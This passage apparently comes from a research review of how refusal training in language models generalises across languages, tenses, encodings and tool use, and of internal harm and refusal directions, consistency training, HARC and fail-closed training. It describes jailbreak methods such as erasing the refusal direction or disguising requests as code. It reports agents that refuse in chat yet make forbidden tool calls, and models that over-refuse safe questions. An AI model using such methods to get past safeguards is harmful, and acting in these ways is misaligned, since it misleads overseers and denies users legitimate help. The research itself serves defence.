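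Transfer also depends on which language the model was trained on. An 8B model trained only on Latvian gave harmful answers to 8% of Latvian requests and 35% of English ones, while the model trained on English did so for 6% of Latvian requests and 1% of English ones. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) offers a partial explanation. Models use much the same internal signal to refuse in different languages, but outside English they often separate harmful requests from harmless ones less clearly.

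### Tense and literary style

Refusal can fail to carry over to a different tense, as it can to a different language. *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?* (2024) found that models often failed to refuse forbidden requests phrased as questions about the past. The paper attributes this to a lack of past-tense requests in the refusal data. Fine-tuning a model on such requests taught it to refuse them.

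The study also suggests why refusal might carry over less well to a change of tense than to translation. Models may represent a concept similarly across languages, while different tenses need distinct representations. The RefusEU results only partly fit this explanation, since refusal did not carry over equally well to every language. Developers have known about the past-tense gap and its remedy since 2024 and may have closed it in current models, but the 2024 results cannot show whether they have.

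There is less evidence on literary style. Wei and colleagues tested one attack labelled "poems", and GPT-4 and Claude v1.3 each helped with 12% of the 32 requests, or about four. When given the same requests in plain form, GPT-4 helped with 3% and Claude with none. These results show that style could matter, but the sample is too small and the models too old to estimate how current models respond to verse.

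### From chat to tools

An agent is a model that can call tools, such as a database query or a payment system, as well as write text. Refusal training mostly rewards a model for what it writes, so the model might refuse a request in chat but carry it out when it has tools. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) cites an early case in which a browser agent built on GPT-4o pursued 98 of 100 harmful tasks despite refusing the same requests in chat.

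*Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) compared how five open-weight models handle harmful requests in chat and when they have tools. The 384 requests covered finance, healthcare, education and law, and each had a chat version and a version for a model with tools. Fixed rules flagged a tool call as unsafe if, for example, it requested protected data or left out a required approval. Of the requests that a model refused in chat, 10% to 52% led to an unsafe call when it had tools. The rules flagged only 1.4% to 3.4% of harmless runs with tools, so false alarms explain little of this result.

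The developer's instructions to the agent changed the result considerably. The right-hand columns show what percentage of the requests refused in chat led to an unsafe call.

| Model | Harmful requests refused in chat (%) | Unsafe call, neutral instructions (%) | Unsafe call, with a safety reminder (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75 | 63 | 39 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76 | 37 | 11 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63 | 25 | 3 |
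| Mistral 7B | 44 | 25 | 23 |
| Command R 7B | 67 | 8 | 4 |

Command R called a tool on only 11% of the harmful requests, but every one of those calls was unsafe, so its low figures don't mean that it chose its actions well.

The chat and tool versions also differed in wording, because the tool versions named particular tools. However, *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) reports more violations with tools even when the prompts were identical, so wording cannot explain the whole gap. The role description and pages of tool specifications in an agent's input may also contribute. *Tool Specifications Matter* (2026) found that this format weakened both refusals and the internal signals associated with them.

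Stronger models have the same problem. Cartagena and Teixeira gave simulated tools to six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, and sent them forbidden requests, most of which used known jailbreak techniques. With neutral instructions, Claude avoided forbidden calls in 80% of runs and the others in 21% to 33%. But Claude often used no tools. In runs where a model called at least one tool, each of the six avoided forbidden calls only 11% to 24% of the time.

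Sometimes a model refused in writing but still made a forbidden tool call in the same run. When the instructions encouraged tool use, 211 of GPT-5.2's 266 written refusals came with such a call. Some of these cases may be less alarming than they sound, because the researchers scored the final reply, after all the tool calls had ended. A model could have looked up private records and then declined to hand them over. The benchmark still counts the lookup as a violation, and in a real system it might already breach access rules.

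### Training on disguised versions

Consistency training is meant to close such gaps. It pairs a plain forbidden request, which the model already refuses, with a disguised version, and trains the model to treat both alike. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) points out that nobody has to label the requests as harmful or train a separate classifier, because the model's own behaviour on the plain version is the target.

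Earlier versions of the method match either the model's outputs or its internal activations. Output matching records the model's refusals of plain requests and fine-tunes the model to give the same replies when those requests are disguised. Activation matching trains the model so that its activations on a disguised request resemble those on the plain one. Han and colleagues argue that output matching encourages a model to memorise surface features of its training examples, because the recorded replies never change during training.

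Their alternative is on-policy, meaning that the model learns from answers it writes during training. It uses two copies of the model. The student copy receives the disguised request x̃ and writes an answer. The teacher copy, which stays frozen, receives the plain request x and computes how probable each token of the student's answer would have been. Training reduces the average of this difference:

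δ_t = log π_θ(y_t | y_<t, x̃) − log π_T(y_t | y_<t, x)

Here y_t is the current token and y_<t is the answer so far. π_θ is the probability that the student assigned to the token, and π_T is the teacher's.

Suppose the student starts a compliant answer with a word that it gives a probability of 0.6 and the teacher gives 0.01. Then δ is log 60, or about 4.1, and the update makes that word less probable. If the student instead starts a refusal with a word that it gives 0.3 and the teacher gives 0.95, δ is about −1.2, and the update makes that word more probable. When both copies give a word the same probability, δ is 0.

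Han and colleagues trained models on 100 requests from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests, paired with disguised versions that an automated attack produced. They then tested the models on 100 other HarmBench requests disguised the same way. The attack success rate, here the share of test requests the model helped with, fell from 32% to 0% for Qwen3-4B, from 38% to 0% for Qwen3-8B and from 36% to 1% for gpt-oss-20b. Output matching did almost as well on this test, with rates of 0%, 4% and 0% respectively.

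An adaptive attacker was harder to stop. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train a separate attacking model against each defended model, rewarding it when it obtained harmful answers. This attacker succeeded on about 97% of test requests against models without the extra training and about 1% against the on-policy models. The paper gives inconsistent success rates for attacks on the output-matching models. The abstract implies 13%, the results section reports 5%, and the introduction gives 87%, which looks like the abstract's defence rate mistaken for an attack rate.

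The comparison also leaves out activation matching, which did well in *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026). An adaptive attacker succeeded against Qwen3-8B every time before training, 30% of the time after output matching, and never after activation matching. Against the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, the attacker still succeeded 14% of the time after activation matching. On-policy training may therefore be a good choice but not the best one.

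#### Effects on other abilities

Han and colleagues tested science questions, instruction following and mathematics after training. Training gpt-oss-20b to resist jailbreaks by output matching reduced its accuracy to single digits on all three, while on-policy training preserved a substantial part of its ability. Across all their experiments, on-policy training matched or beat output matching to within the margin of error. They did not test coding, long documents or conversation quality. On-policy training also takes more compute, since the student must generate new answers at every step and the teacher must score them.

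#### Unfamiliar disguises

The HarmBench split shows the training carries over to new harmful requests. It is weaker evidence that the training carries over to new disguises, because the same kind of automated rewording produced both the training and test versions. The adaptive attacker adds some variety, since it could search for wordings that got past the defence. But the main jailbreak experiments did not include other languages, encodings or tool use, where the gaps described above arise. A model that has learned to refuse reworded requests may still make a forbidden tool call.

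In *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) found that wider transfer depended on the method. Output matching on jailbreak data also reduced sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's wrong answer. When they trained models to stay calm after repeated rejection, output matching worked, but the three methods that match internal states made the models less calm and also weakened refusal of harmful requests. A developer who finds transfer between two problems can't assume that it extends to a third.

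Consistency training, which teaches a model to treat a disguised request like the plain version, also helps only if the model refuses the plain version. The jailbreak data contained no harmless requests in similar disguises, so a model could also have satisfied the training by refusing anything that looked disguised. Han and colleagues report that, on gpt-oss-20b, output matching caused much more over-refusal than the on-policy method.

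### Measuring over-refusal

*XSTest* and OR-Bench (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2025), the two widely used tests of over-refusal, count refusals of harmless requests written as ordinary text. Jailbreak tests use disguised requests, but usually only harmful ones, so neither kind of test typically includes disguised harmless requests.

In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared how often four small open-weight models refused 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on matching topics. They replaced letters in the requests with look-alike characters and used a standard template that announces the encoding.

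| Model | Plain harmful refused (%) | Plain harmless refused (%) | Encoded harmful refused (%) | Encoded harmless refused (%) | Harm gap, plain | Harm gap, encoded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92 | 10 | 99 | 99 | 0.82 | 0.00 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 92 | 11 | 91 | 30 | 0.81 | 0.61 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 95 | 16 | 93 | 48 | 0.79 | 0.45 |
| Mistral 7B | 38 | 1 | 91 | 63 | 0.37 | 0.28 |

The harm gap, also known as Youden's J, is the refusal rate for harmful requests minus the rate for harmless ones. When requests were encoded, Llama refused harmful and harmless ones equally often, and Mistral refused far more of both than it did without encoding. A conventional jailbreak test would miss this because it would measure only refusals of encoded harmful requests. By that measure, Llama looks safest and Mistral appears much safer with encoding than without it.

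The researchers also put the template around ordinary, unencoded text. Llama then refused 83% of the harmless requests, compared with 10% without the template, so the template caused most of the narrowing between its refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests. The template made almost no difference to Qwen, whose gap narrowed only when the characters changed.

These are small models, and the size of the loss depends on the encoding. With a different set of characters, Llama refused 59% of harmful requests and 41% of harmless ones. A developer might also accept a model that refuses all encoded text, since few legitimate users send it. But unless the developer also tests harmless requests, they can't tell whether the model is recognising harm or rejecting a format.

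Some of the low attack success rates in the RefusEU results could reflect over-refusal. The preferred answer to every training request was a refusal, and the safety test contained only harmful requests, so it could not show whether the model also refused harmless ones. Scores on a general knowledge test barely changed, but few of its questions resemble forbidden requests, so it may have missed over-refusal too.

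*AgentBoundary* (2026) tests agents on tasks that vary separately in how risky they look and whether the user has permission for them. GPT-5.5 blocked 99.5% of the unauthorised actions that looked routine, but completed only 28.7% of the authorised tasks that looked risky.

### The category or its examples

After refusal training in English, the 70B Llama model's rate of harmful answers to Latvian requests fell from 57% to 7.5%. That training included no Latvian refusals, so refusal training evidently teaches something more general than a list of requests.

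A model trained to refuse may be responding to the forbidden category itself or to features that often accompany forbidden requests, such as alarming vocabulary or an odd format. Testing it on harmless requests with the same features helps to distinguish the two. In such tests, Llama 3.1 8B completely lost the distinction between harmful and harmless requests under one encoding, while Qwen2.5 7B kept about three quarters of its gap between them. What triggers refusal therefore varies between models, and it can vary within one model depending on how the request is disguised.

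Training can improve how well a model distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones. The developers of Tülu 3 trained it on data that included harmless requests resembling forbidden ones, and they published versions of the model from each stage. Zhang and colleagues compared the first and last of these versions. The harm gap rose from 0.55 to 0.80 on plain requests and from 0.20 to 0.46 on encoded ones, mostly because the model refused fewer harmless requests. Encoding a request still lowered the harm gap by 0.34 in the last version, compared with 0.35 in the first.

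## How recognising harm and refusing are linked inside the model

A model may help with a forbidden request because it did not recognise the harm, or because it recognised the harm and still did not refuse. A developer would fix the first problem by teaching the model to recognise more kinds of harmful request, and the second by making recognition lead more reliably to refusal. The model's answers look the same in both cases, so researchers study the numbers it computes before it answers.

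### Activations and directions

A language model processes text through a stack of layers. At every layer, each token has an activation, which is a list of numbers, usually thousands, that carries information about that token and the text before it.

Researchers look for concepts in these lists by comparing averages. They run the model on n requests of one kind, x_1 to x_n, and m requests of another, z_1 to z_m. Each time they take the activation h at the same layer and token position, and then they subtract one average from the other:

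r = (1/n) Σ h(x_i) − (1/m) Σ h(z_j)

The result, r, is the direction in which the two sets differ on average.

Suppose an activation had only two numbers. Two harmful requests give (4, 5) and (6, 7), with a mean of (5, 6), and two harmless ones give (1, 3) and (3, 1), with a mean of (2, 2). Subtracting the harmless mean from the harmful mean gives the direction (3, 4), and dividing that by its length, 5, gives (0.6, 0.8). To score an activation, a researcher multiplies its first number by 0.6 and its second by 0.8, then adds the results. The harmful mean scores 7.8 and the harmless mean 2.8. A new request at (4, 4) scores 5.6, slightly closer to the harmful mean.

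Cosine similarity measures how alike two directions are. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The direction (4, −3) is at right angles to (3, 4), so adding it to the new request's activation changes the activation to (8, 1) but leaves the score at 5.6. A model could therefore represent harm along one direction and refusal along another, so that a change in one need not affect the other.

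### The refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for a direction in the activations that controls refusal in 13 open-weight chat models (1.8 billion to 72 billion parameters). They compared each model's activations on 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests, at every layer and at each token between the end of the request and the start of the reply. For each model, they kept the direction that best controlled refusal on a separate set of requests.

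Erasing this direction from the activations made models that had refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests refuse far fewer. Adding it made models refuse harmless requests. For example, Gemma 7B declined to list the benefits of yoga because yoga could be dangerous. These interventions show that the direction affects refusal rather than merely accompanying it. Researchers now call it the refusal direction.

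Later studies have found that refusal involves several directions. Coalson and Hong (2026) acknowledge this in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, but in their tests on four models, removing a single direction was still enough to disable refusal. All six jailbreak methods they examined also weakened the activation of that direction, by up to 83%.

Researchers compute the direction as the difference between the averages for harmful and harmless requests. The models refused the harmful requests and accepted the harmless ones, so the direction could represent harm, refusal or both.

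### Measuring harmfulness and refusal separately

Chat software puts fixed markers around each request, including some between the request and the reply. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared activations at the last token of the request with those at the last marker before the reply. The model has processed the whole request at both points.

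Without the markers, the refusal rate for plainly harmful requests fell from 96.0% to 58.9% in Llama 3 8B, from 98.0% to 81.3% in Qwen2 7B and from 100% to 85.3% in Llama 2 7B. Zhao and colleagues therefore suspected that the models already represent harm when the request ends, and determine whether to refuse at the markers.

They tested this on the models' mistakes, meaning harmful requests that a model accepted and harmless ones that it refused. For each mistake, they checked whether its activation was more like the average for correctly refused harmful requests or the average for correctly accepted harmless ones:

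s = cos(h, μ_refused harmful) − cos(h, μ_accepted harmless)

Here cos is cosine similarity and each μ is an average activation. A positive s places the request with the refused harmful ones.

At the last token of the request, requests mostly grouped by whether they were harmful, even when the model accepted a harmful one or refused a harmless one. At the markers, they grouped instead by whether the model refused them. In Llama 2, this change appeared only in the later layers.

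So the models accepted many harmful requests that they still represented as harmful, but the number varied between models. The table shows the share of mistakes and successful jailbreaks that the measurement at the end of the request classified correctly.

| Requests | Llama 2 7B (%) | Llama 3 8B (%) | Qwen2 7B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, accepted without a jailbreak | 93.9 | 59.3 | 54.6 |
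| Harmless, refused | 100.0 | 78.5 | 91.6 |
| Jailbroken by persuasion | 41.6 | 65.0 | 75.0 |
| Jailbroken by a prompt template | 100.0 | 100.0 | 53.5 |
| Jailbroken by an automatically optimised suffix | 100.0 | 91.0 | 100.0 |

When Llama 2 failed to refuse a harmful request, its internal harm signal was usually still intact, except when the request used persuasion. The other two models accepted some harmful requests without a jailbreak, and more than 40% of these did not register as harmful by this measure. The measure may be wrong in some of these cases. Zhao and colleagues improved it by adding more varied examples to the averages, but it could still fail on unfamiliar kinds of request. They propose using it to monitor models as well as to study them.

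#### Testing cause

Zhao and colleagues then computed a harmfulness direction at the end of the request and a refusal direction at the markers, and added each to the activations of harmless requests. At each direction's most effective layer, adding the harmfulness direction made Llama 3 refuse 94% of these requests, and adding the refusal direction made it refuse 100%. The harmfulness direction produced far fewer refusals in the other two models. The two directions had little in common, with a cosine similarity of about 0.1 in Llama 2.

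Since both directions could cause refusals, the researchers devised a task in which the two should have opposite effects. They asked the model whether a request could cause harm and told it to answer "Certainly" or "No". Strengthening the harm direction should produce "Certainly", while strengthening the refusal direction should produce "No".

When the model was asked whether a harmless request was harmful, adding the harmfulness direction changed its answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". For harmful requests, subtracting the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "No", but subtracting the refusal direction did not. The harmfulness direction therefore changed the model's stated judgement of harm, while the refusal direction mainly affected whether the reply sounded like a refusal.

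A later attempt to reproduce this had mixed results. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, found that adding a harm direction flipped 33% of such answers in Qwen2.5 14B. In Llama 3.1 8B, it flipped 23% at first, but none in a stricter test that compared it with random directions of the same strength.

The harmfulness signal is also more specific to each category than the refusal signal. Zhao and colleagues found that in Qwen2, the harmfulness direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine similarity of 0.6 with the harmfulness directions for other categories, while the equivalent average for refusal directions was 0.89. A developer who adds a category may therefore be able to rely on the model's existing refusal signal, but the model must also recognise the new kind of harm.

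### Layers where the signals separate

The link between the signals also depends on the layer. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared the harm and refusal directions at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B. The directions were most alike around layer 12 and differed most between layers 20 and 28, near the end of the network. Qwen2.5 7B showed a similar pattern.

At layer 27, different classes of successful jailbreak left different traces:

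- Role-play suppressed the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal active.
- Automated rewording suppressed the harmfulness signal but left the refusal signal active.
- Disguising a request as code suppressed both.

The result for rewording is puzzling because the models complied even though the refusal signal was active. Coalson and Hong found that the same rewording method weakened the refusal direction. Their result may differ because they averaged over all layers and used other models. Still, a strong refusal signal at one late layer evidently does not guarantee a refusal.

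Chua and colleagues also measured the two signals over the first 32 tokens of the replies. Both were strong while the models answered requests disguised by role-play or rewording, and moderate when the disguise was code. The researchers conclude that a model can recognise harmful content as it writes it, even if it did not recognise the request as harmful, but too late to change course. But the measurement may simply detect harmful text. They computed the harmfulness direction for replies by comparing harmful replies with benign ones, so any harmful reply should score high, whether or not the model could have used that signal to stop.

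### What refusal depends on

A model could refuse because of a narrow signal of harm or because of a broader moral assessment. Reblitz-Richardson tried to distinguish these two explanations in four open-weight models. He used three sets of moral stories and statements to find directions related to right and wrong, then compared those directions with the ones for harm and refusal.

In OLMo-3 7B, whose developers have released versions from throughout its training, the moral directions formed during pretraining. Their cosine similarity to those in the final pretrained version rose from 0.869 at an early stage to 0.999. The pretrained model had only a weak precursor of the refusal direction, with a similarity of 0.155 to its final form. Refusal training therefore seems to have created most of the refusal direction, building on moral distinctions the model could already represent.

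To test for a causal link, Reblitz-Richardson used 42 pairs of similarly worded requests, one harmful and one harmless. He copied part of the activation from one request into the other and measured how far the model's refusal signal and moral judgement moved. Copying one moral dimension moved judgement by 5% of the full effect, and copying 16 moved it by 66%. Refusal moved by 3% with one dimension and 27% with three, then levelled off at 24% with 16. About three quarters of the effect on refusal came from outside the moral dimensions, and most of the remainder came from dimensions concerning harm.

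The contrast is uncertain in this sample. For a related comparison between refusal and judgement, the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.07 to 0.39, which includes zero, so there may be no difference. The study is a preprint by a single researcher, who ran the full test only on OLMo-3.

OLMo-3's behaviour fits the idea that its refusals depend on a narrow signal. Reblitz-Richardson wrote a severity ladder, a series of requests worded as similarly as possible but with increasingly harmful intent. The requests range from help setting a monthly budget, through hiding business income from the tax authority, to laundering money from an illegal sale. OLMo-3 refused only about 17% of the most serious requests, while Llama 3.1 8B refused nine out of ten harmful requests in a comparable test.

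The families also differed internally.

| Model | What refusal depended on | When the decision became fixed |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3 7B | Mainly harm | Late: removing harmful content still reversed it at the layer tested |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Broad moral content | Early: removing harmful content no longer reversed it at that layer |
| Qwen2.5 7B | More than the harm signal alone; the sample was too small to say how much more | Late: the decision could still move both ways |
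| gpt-oss-20b | Harm, according to correlations only | After the prompt: the chain of thought could still reverse it |

In Llama, the moral dimensions accounted for 85% of the full effect on refusal, close to their 79% share of the effect on moral judgement. Erasing the refusal direction cut Llama's accuracy at moral judgement from 75% to 60%, but OLMo-3's only from 75% to 73%. An edit that mainly affects refusal in one model family can therefore also damage moral judgement in another.

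Reblitz-Richardson suggests that refusals based on a broader moral assessment become fixed earlier and are harder to reverse. But the models compared also differ in size, training data and whether they reason before answering, and these differences may explain the pattern instead.

### Refusal in the first few tokens

Qi and colleagues proposed in 2024 that safety training is shallow because it mostly changes the first few tokens of a reply. Refusals in the training data normally begin with the first word, so the model learns to start replies that way but gets little practice at stopping after it has begun to help.

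Suppose a model begins its reply to a harmful request with a refusal 99% of the time, but switches to refusing only 2% of the time once it has written a helpful first sentence. It would appear almost perfectly safe when tested with plain requests, yet a jailbreak that affected only the opening words of its reply would remove nearly all of its protection.

One remedy is to train on recovery examples, in which a reply starts harmfully and then turns into a refusal. Coalson and Hong compared this method with others on five models, using six jailbreak methods. They measured the average attack success rate, which is the share of replies that a judge model classified as harmful. On Llama 3 8B, recovery training cut this rate from 10.9% to 2.2%, but the share of safe *XSTest* questions that the model refused rose from 2% to 74%. On Qwen2.5 14B, the rate fell from 28.5% to 9.0% without the model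 refusing more safe questions. On Gemma 2 9B, it fell only from 47.5% to 39.6%.

Those six jailbreak methods change the request, not the start of the reply, so the results do not directly measure whether a model recovers from a bad start. The results do show that recovery training alone gives uneven protection against jailbreaks in general and sometimes makes the model refuse far too many questions.

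DeepRefusal trains a model on recovery examples and also trains it to refuse while the refusal direction is missing from some layers. In the same comparison, its average attack success rate was 3.3%, compared with 11.1% for training on recovery examples alone. The model still refused about 40% of the safe *XSTest* questions.

### Coupling harmfulness to refusal

If some jailbreaks suppress one signal and leave the other active, training might tie the two together. This is the idea behind HARC, short for Harmfulness-And-Refusal Coupling. At layers where the directions are well separated, training adds a penalty for each harmful request:

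L = max(0, m − p_harm) + max(0, m − p_ref)

Here p_harm is the cosine similarity between the activation at the end of the request and the harmfulness direction, and p_ref is the cosine similarity between the activation at the markers and the refusal direction. For harmful requests, both should reach the margin m. If m is 0.5, a harmful request with a p_harm of 0.6 and a p_ref of 0.1 gets a penalty of 0.4, all of it because p_ref is too low. Harmless requests get a penalty if either value is above zero.

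Training applies the same penalties to the first 32 tokens of the reply, so harm that only becomes apparent there can still trigger a refusal. It also rewards explicit refusals of harmful requests and keeps answers to harmless requests close to the original model's.

Chua and colleagues tested HARC against jailbreaks that use rewording, persuasion, nested fiction and code. The table gives the average attack success rate (the share of replies that complied with the harmful request) and the share of safe *XSTest* questions refused. Representation bending is another method that changes activations during training.

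| Training | Llama 3.1 8B: attacks succeeding (%) | Llama 3.1 8B: safe questions refused (%) | Qwen2.5 7B: attacks succeeding (%) | Qwen2.5 7B: safe questions refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 43.0 | 10.9 | 63.2 | 9.1 |
| Supervised refusals | 15.7 | 23.9 | 25.7 | 33.9 |
| DPO | 6.7 | 48.8 | 32.4 | 16.5 |
| Representation bending | 7.8 | 87.8 | 1.9 | 100.0 |
| HARC | 9.2 | 3.5 | 13.3 | 2.6 |
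| HARC and DPO | 1.5 | 10.0 | 26.0 | 5.7 |

DPO and representation bending had lower attack success rates than HARC on Llama, although the paper's introduction credits HARC with the strongest resistance to attacks. HARC's advantage was that it resisted most attacks while refusing fewer safe questions than the original model. Its average scores on general tests of knowledge, mathematics, coding and instruction following hardly changed. Adding DPO to HARC made Llama even safer but doubled the attack success rate on Qwen, so the combination needs testing on each model.

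HARC and supervised refusal training used the same data, so the difference between them comes from the coupling penalty and other changes to the training objective.

HARC reduced the success rate of requests disguised as code only from 35.0% to 29.0% on Llama and from 41.7% to 34.0% on Qwen. Chua and colleagues think this is because such requests activate neither direction, leaving little for HARC to strengthen. But the formula heavily penalises a request when both values are near zero, so a lack of disguised requests in the training data may also contribute.

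HARC also worked on a larger model, Llama 3.1 70B. Attacks using rewording, persuasion and nested fiction succeeded less than 1% of the time, and the success rate of attacks using code fell from 68.8% to 24.2%. But the researchers did not test attackers who knew about the coupling and tried to defeat it. Someone able to retrain the model could undo HARC with about 160 harmful examples.

### Building several routes to refusal

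Coalson and Hong instead try to ensure that a model can still refuse when a jailbreak suppresses one direction. In engineering, a system is fail-open if it permits things it should block when part of it fails, and fail-closed if it still blocks them. Coalson and Hong describe ordinary refusal training as fail-open because losing one direction is enough to disable refusal.

Their method, published in February 2026, repeats the following steps ten times:

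1. Find a direction that controls refusal in the current model.
2. Remove it, along with all those found earlier, from the activations while the model processes harmful requests.
3. Train the model to refuse under these conditions, while keeping its answers to harmless requests close to the original.

In the earlier example with two numbers, removing the component along (3, 4) would force the model to use the remaining direction, (4, −3). A real activation has many more directions, so the method can repeat the removal several times.

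The table averages results over five models with 2 billion to 14 billion parameters. Coalson and Hong reran three of the six jailbreak methods against each trained model, which is a harder test than reusing jailbreaks prepared for the original model. The conversation score comes from MT-Bench, a public test.

| Training | Attack success rate (%) | Safe *XSTest* questions refused (%) | Conversation score (of 10) |
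|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 28.4 | 7.6 | 6.6 |
| Recovery examples | 11.1 | 41.2 | 4.9 |
| Adversarial training on the model's input representations | 4.5 | 53.6 | 5.6 |
| DeepRefusal | 3.3 | 40.4 | 5.8 |
| Latent adversarial training | 2.1 | 38.8 | 5.9 |
| Fail-closed training | 1.6 | 20.4 | 6.3 |

Latent adversarial training, which disturbs a model's activations during training and teaches it to refuse anyway, was almost as safe as fail-closed training. The gap of 0.44 percentage points was not statistically significant (p = 0.051). The two methods differed more clearly in over-refusal, but fail-closed training included 200 *XSTest* prompts, and the test used 50 other prompts from the same collection. This may have made its result look better than it would on unfamiliar questions. Llama 2 7B still refused 54% of the test prompts after fail-closed training.

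The new routes to refusal seem to be independent in Llama 3 8B. Removing all ten directions raised the rate of harmful answers only from 0% to 1%. In a comparison model, each training round removed only the latest direction, leaving the earlier ones available. Removing all ten from that model raised the rate to 97%. The jailbreaks weakened the first five directions in the fail-closed model by 10% to 58%, and no jailbreak suppressed all five.

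The last five directions were hardly active on harmful requests. Coalson and Hong suspect that later rounds taught the model to refuse in ways that linear directions do not capture. An attack that scrambles word order still succeeded against Gemma 2 9B 21.5% of the time, down from 82.0%.

### Three properties that conflict

A comparison from September 2026 is less encouraging about standard training methods. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, trained three base models to refuse, using each of three methods:

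- Supervised training on example answers.
- Supervised training on answers that start with reasoning about safety.
- ORPO, a preference method similar to DPO that does not need a frozen reference model.

They wanted refusals that did not depend on a few components an attacker could disable, that could be strengthened without damaging the model's other abilities, and that developers could correct with small, local edits.

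The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded on StrongREJECT and on WildJailbreak, another set of harmful prompts, and the percentage of *XSTest* questions refused.

| Model and training | WildJailbreak | StrongREJECT | *XSTest* questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, supervised | 47.8 | 34.3 | 59.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, with reasoning | 45.3 | 6.7 | 42.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ORPO | 21.8 | 1.2 | 34.4 |
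| Gemma 2 9B, supervised | 44.2 | 31.0 | 36.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B, with reasoning | 38.6 | 7.9 | 0.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B, ORPO | 3.4 | 0.0 | 31.6 |
| Qwen3 8B, supervised | 35.3 | 7.4 | 62.4 |
| Qwen3 8B, with reasoning | 36.6 | 4.3 | 24.0 |
| Qwen3 8B, ORPO | 18.8 | 3.8 | 32.0 |

ORPO resisted jailbreaks best overall but refused about a third of the safe questions. Training with reasoning nearly eliminated over-refusal in Gemma, but more than a third of the WildJailbreak attacks still worked. The comparison does not completely isolate the effect of the training method, because ORPO used 11,179 prompts and the other methods used 20,000.

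The training methods produced refusal differently inside the model. In Llama, supervised training gave one attention head (a component that moves information between tokens) a dominant influence on refusal, while ORPO spread the influence across several other components. In Gemma, both methods spread it fairly evenly. In all three models, the refusal directions from supervised training and ORPO were more similar to each other than to the direction from training with reasoning.

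Whether strengthening refusal damaged other abilities depended more on the model than on how it was trained. When Nguyen and colleagues shifted Llama's activations modestly towards refusal, accuracy on a general knowledge test fell from 35.5% to 16.5% in the version trained with supervised learning and from 28.5% to 11.5% in the version trained with ORPO. Doubling the shift reduced both scores to zero. Gemma's accuracy stayed stable, and Qwen's fell or held steady depending on the layer.

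Changing a single attention head did little for the supervised version of Gemma, made over-refusal worse in the ORPO version and caused Llama to repeat itself. Changing whole layers was more effective. In the version of Gemma trained with reasoning, pushing the model towards refusal at the layers where the refusal direction was strongest cut the attack success rate by 18.8 percentage points.

None of the nine trained models had all three properties. This does not prove that the properties are incompatible, and Nguyen and colleagues did not test HARC or fail-closed training, both of which largely preserved general ability in separate experiments. Still, spreading refusal across components makes it harder to edit. If no single component controls refusal, an attacker cannot disable it by suppressing one, but a developer also cannot fix over-refusal by changing one.

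### Larger models and more complex signals

Most of the detailed measurements come from open-weight models with 2 billion to 20 billion parameters. The refusal direction also appears in models of up to 72 billion, and Chua and colleagues found a similar separation between layers in Llama models with 8 billion and 70 billion. Zhao and colleagues tested the separate encoding of harm and refusal only in models of 7 billion and 8 billion, and say the result may not extend to larger ones. Outside researchers cannot check the largest commercial systems because these methods need access to a model's activations and often its parameters.

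A direction also captures only a linear difference between two sets of requests. Some researchers think that refusal occupies a cone containing many directions, and that the usual calculation finds only its centre. If so, a model with a low score along one direction may still represent the harm in a form that the calculation misses.

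## Why a model that reasons about manipulation can still comply

An optimistic argument about manipulation starts from the fact that a reasoning model can examine a suspicious request in words before it answers. A capable model has seen descriptions of the widely known jailbreaks during pretraining, so it can identify the technique, work out what the user is really after and decline. A new technique need not defeat it either. The attacker wants a usable answer to a forbidden request, so the prompt has to contain that request, however well disguised. *ARMOR* (Zhao, Ma and colleagues, 2026) builds a defence on this observation. OpenAI's results with deliberative alignment, which trains a model to reason about the policy, also fit the argument.

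For recognising manipulation to lead to refusal, four things have to happen:

1. The model notices the disguise or the pressure.
2. It works out what a full answer would give the user.
3. It judges that this is forbidden, and holds to that judgement until it has finished reasoning.
4. The judgement settles the answer, whatever the user says next and whatever the model takes the conversation to be for.

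If each of the four steps succeeds 95% of the time when the earlier ones have succeeded, all four succeed about 81% of the time (0.95⁴). The model would then answer nearly one in five manipulated requests, unless something else made it refuse.

### Looking for the real request

In ARMOR, Zhao, Ma and colleagues train Qwen2.5-7B to carry out these steps explicitly. Before answering, the model compares the request with a library of known jailbreak strategies and uses the closest match to work out the core intent. It then checks that intent, not the original wording, against a written policy.

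The library and the policy are in the system prompt, so a developer can add a strategy without retraining the model. During training, the researchers removed random entries from the library so that the model would learn to consult it instead of memorising it. For harmless requests, the model should identify no strategy and treat the request itself as the intent. Each training example had a known strategy and intent, so a grading model could score every step separately. The researchers used the better and worse versions of each step for preference training.

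They tested the result against two automated attacks that revise a request based on the target's answers. The table shows the percentage of requests each model complied with and the percentage of safe *XSTest* questions it refused. STAIR and STAR-1 are other methods for training a model to reason about safety.

| Model | Plain requests | Adaptive attacks (average) | WildJailbreak | Safe questions refused |
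|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, original | 2 | 97 | 78.4 | 3.2 |
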